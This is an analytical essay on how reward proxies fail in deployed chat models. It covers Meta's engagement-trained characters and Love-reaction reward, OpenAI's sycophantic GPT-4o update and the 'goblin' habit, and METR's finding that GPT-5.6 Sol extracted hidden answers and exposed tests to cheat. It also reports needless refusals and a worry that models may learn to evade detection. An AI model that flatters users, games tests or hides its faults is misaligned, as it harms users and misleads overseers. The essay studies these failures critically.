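Randomised tests on users give better evidence than popularity. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Annotators chose the more engaging of two responses, and the team fitted a 70-billion-parameter reward model to these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. The team then trained the chat model against the reward model, released the result, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle. By April 2025 they had produced 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch.

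For each release, Meta randomly gave some users the new model and others the current one, and compared the two groups for a week. "Breadth" measures how regularly the average user engages at all, and "depth" measures the amount of engagement among those who do. Seven of the eight releases raised both, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. Not all of the gains came from preference training, since image generation alone added 1.7% to breadth in one version.

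The gains were smaller when people judged the responses directly. Before the launch, annotators preferred each new version to its predecessor in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model scored it higher in 53.6% to 57.6%. Selecting on an imperfect score should produce a gap like this even when the selection works.

Engagement is also a proxy, and what it leaves out depends on what people want from the product. The last version before launch solved 50.5% of the problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model that Meta started from. On MBPP, a programming benchmark, the score fell from 86.0% to 66.6%. These declines matter little to someone who wants to chat with a fictional pirate, but they do matter to someone who also wants help with homework.

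### The eighth release

Version 12 was the exception. It raised breadth by only 0.05% and lowered depth by 2.9%. On prompts from user traffic, the reward model had scored its responses above those of version 11 in 70.7% of cases, compared with the 50% to 65% typical of successful releases. On prompts from internal traffic, the figure was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues, reporting on their own released system, conclude that reinforcement learning had overfitted the reward model and pushed the policy into regions where the scores were unreliable.

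The figures don't establish what caused the drop. The test compared version 12 with version 11, and training appears to start from Llama again for each version, so the result doesn't show whether reinforcement learning made version 12 worse than its own starting checkpoint. Version 11 was also a strong baseline, as it had just raised depth by 18.2%. If the changes multiply, version 12's depth was still about 15% above version 10's. Nie and colleagues also link the drop to an excess of emojis in version 12, but emoji use had already jumped in version 11, which did very well.

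A win rate of 70.7% is also not very high. If Meta had drawn two responses from version 11 and kept the one with the higher score, that response would have beaten a third draw 66.7% of the time. The best of three would have beaten a fourth draw 75% of the time. Gao and colleagues chose the best of up to 60,000 samples. Either Meta's reward model became unreliable much sooner than theirs did, or training changed the policy much more than the win rate suggests, or something else went wrong with version 12.

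Meta now tries to keep the win rate below 65%, ideally at about 60%, and treats a large gap between the two kinds of traffic as a warning. Engagement grew again in the next three versions. The team thinks this growth validates the limit, but it had also changed the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data.

The frequent retraining was probably more important than any limit, because the reward models quickly became less accurate on new data. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 picked the preferred response in 72.5% of that batch's comparisons, but in only 57.2% of those in the next batch, dated 18 October. On comparisons that annotators made during live chats, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to 50.3%, which is no better than guessing. After retraining on the October data, accuracy was 72.1% on the October batch and 64.4% on the October live-chat comparisons.

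In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues argue that models and evaluators that adapt to each other often develop shared blind spots. At Meta, needless refusals on user traffic started above 20%, rose in some versions and later fell below 5%, and the emojis also became rarer again. But Meta was measuring both, so these improvements don't settle whether there were also blind spots, which by definition nobody measures.

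### A live test with a comparison run

Version 12 had no otherwise identical version trained with less optimisation to compare it with. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports such a comparison for Meta's general assistant. Users can mark a response with a heart, called a Love reaction, and do so for about one message in 1,000. The team trained a reward model on a million examples to predict these reactions. Across ten earlier models not optimised for Love reactions, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the actual reaction rate, which few proxies match.

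The team then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in the weight of the Love score. The weights for helpfulness and safety, which had their own reward models, stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the Love score | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
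| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose as intended, so the reward model still predicted them. The problem was the reaction itself, because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The aggressive version said goodbye to users who had no plans to leave. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, it wished them well and said goodbye over and over. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

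The goodbyes contributed little to the gain. They appeared in about 2.1 more responses per 100, and if each was twice as likely as usual to earn a heart, they accounted for about two of the 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. Most of the rest probably came from the warmer, more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues noticed, so a developer could penalise the goodbyes and keep nearly all the gain.

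This test supports the first three steps of the argument for failure unusually well, because only the weight differed between versions. It is weaker evidence for the fourth step, that the harm outweighs the gain, because the helpfulness figures come from another reward model and nobody reports asking users whether the answers helped them. If the 16% is a change in that model's average score, it also means little by itself, because the zero point of such scores is arbitrary. Han and colleagues favoured the moderate version, which had no visible bursts of goodbyes.

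### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had no such comparison when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first post about the update, on 29 April, OpenAI blamed this on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It gave a fuller account three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

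The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, what ChatGPT remembered about users and how recent its data was. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a flattering answer normally scores 1 point less than an honest one, and each of three changes narrows the gap by 0.4. Any one change leaves the flattering answer 0.6 behind, but all three put it 0.2 ahead. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.5$, one change multiplies the odds of flattery by $e^{0.8}$, or about 2.2, and all three multiply them by $e^{2.4}$, or about 11. If 1% of answers were flattering before, one change raises the share to about 2%, which testers could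 easily miss, and all three raise it to about 10%.

OpenAI's review before the launch had three relevant parts:

- **Offline tests** generally looked good, but none of the tests that decided on the launch measured sycophancy.
- **A trial with a small share of users** suggested that they liked the new model.
- **Expert testers** had no instruction to look for sycophancy. Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

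OpenAI trusted the users over the testers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The trial was a poor check on this update because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. Good results were therefore likely whether or not the answers had improved.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It monitored the model over the weekend and by Sunday, 27 April, saw that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

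OpenAI does not say whether a learned reward model turned the ratings into rewards. One probably did, because no user had rated the answers generated during training, so something had to predict their ratings. If so, the episode fulfils the first three steps: the new signal sometimes favoured agreement over honesty, a policy existed that did well on it by being agreeable, and training produced that policy.

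The fourth step depends on OpenAI's judgement that the update was worse than the previous version. That judgement is probably right, but the company published no measure of the harm. The fifth step, that nobody notices and corrects the harm in time, is false for the system as a whole, because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It may be true for individual users. The rollback on Monday came too late for anyone who had quit a job or stopped taking medication that weekend with the model's encouragement.

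### Goblins

Another fault took much longer to correct, though it was far less serious. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces this habit to a reward signal for "Nerdy", one of several personalities that ChatGPT users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the Nerdy reward scored answers that mentioned these creatures higher than answers to the same problems that didn't.

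The Nerdy personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many on average as other responses. The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, yet during training these mentions grew by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because the models' own outputs, including ones that mentioned goblins, went into later training data.

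OpenAI first measured the increase in November 2025, when mentions of goblins had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. It retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against them in Codex, its coding tool. Although the fault was obvious and unwanted, correcting it took months.

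The case shows that a reward can spread a habit well beyond the setting it was meant for, an effect most of the theorems do not cover. The harm was trivial, though. OpenAI again refers only to a "reward signal", without saying what produced it. It is hard to write ordinary code that rewards a playful style, but a language model with written instructions could supply that reward as easily as a network fitted to human preferences.

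### Cheating on coded tests

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found proxy gaming when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks scored by programs. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task the model completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes people. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it submitted intermediate work containing exploits that revealed the hidden tests.

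METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup, and the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
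| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the model is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 by the usual method, and can do nearly seven weeks of full-time human work by the most generous one. The estimates differ so much because a model's horizon is the task length at which its success rate crosses 50%. Suppose that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails four and cheats on three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 43% if those attempts are discarded and 60% if cheating counts as success. Only the last rate puts tasks of that length within its horizon. METR doesn't regard any of its three estimates as robust.

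These results matter for proxies in general because passing a hidden test is a proxy for doing the task, and a capable model found ways to pass without doing it. Looking only at the score would have meant overestimating the model by a factor of more than 20.

METR's figures are not direct evidence about learned reward models. The tests were code, and the model could access and extract the answers. A learned reward model that reads a finished answer has no answer file to extract, and it makes different kinds of errors. METR was also evaluating the model, not training it, so we can't tell from the figures which rewards, if any, led it to cheat. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect the rate of cheating.

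The same caution applies to other incidents of 2026. In an assessment of its models' cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it is fixing or removing training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. An environment consists of a task and a way of scoring it, which can be coded or learned, so the statement is no basis for blaming the incidents on learned reward models.

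### How far the record can be trusted

Of the systems described here, only the one that used Love reactions had comparison runs that isolated the effect of the reward. The GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so even OpenAI can offer only an "early assessment" of the cause. Meta's engagement figures show that whole releases worked, but those releases combined new images, new data and new rewards, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the rewards either.

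Developers also decide what to publish. The programmer Simon Willison called OpenAI's first post on sycophancy "relatively thin" and welcomed the second as much more thorough (Willison, 2025). If OpenAI had published only the first, nobody outside the company would know about the testers' doubts. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve its post. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

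The known failures are the ones that somebody noticed, could explain and chose to describe, so counting them doesn't show how common failure is. Meta's eight releases are better evidence, because the successes are on record too. But one failure in eight is compatible with an underlying failure rate anywhere from 0.3% to 53%, even if each release counts as an independent trial.

A lack of reported faults would also be hard to interpret. METR takes some comfort from how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggests that OpenAI would detect worse tendencies too. If a later model showed far fewer faults, METR would worry that it had learned to evade detection.

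It is also unclear how strongly developers optimise. OpenAI's posts give no reward weights, KL divergences or numbers of updates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the GPT-4o update went past a peak like the one Gao and colleagues measured or used a badly chosen mix of rewards. Training for a successful system might have stopped well short of the peak, so its success would not show what longer training would do.

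*When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that users complicate the measurements further by adapting to the system. Suppose a writing assistant satisfies people on 90% of easy requests and 30% of difficult ones, and half of all requests are difficult. Average satisfaction is 60%. If people learn to stop making difficult requests, average satisfaction rises to 90% even though the assistant is no better. A new model that handles difficult requests well might then show no gain in a week-long trial, because hardly anyone would make such requests.

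Some harms take much longer than a week to appear. OpenAI says its evaluations before the GPT-4o launch didn't cover emotional reliance, although it had research under way on the subject. It also says it was surprised by how many people now ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A trial that counts reactions and return visits could record growing dependence as a success.
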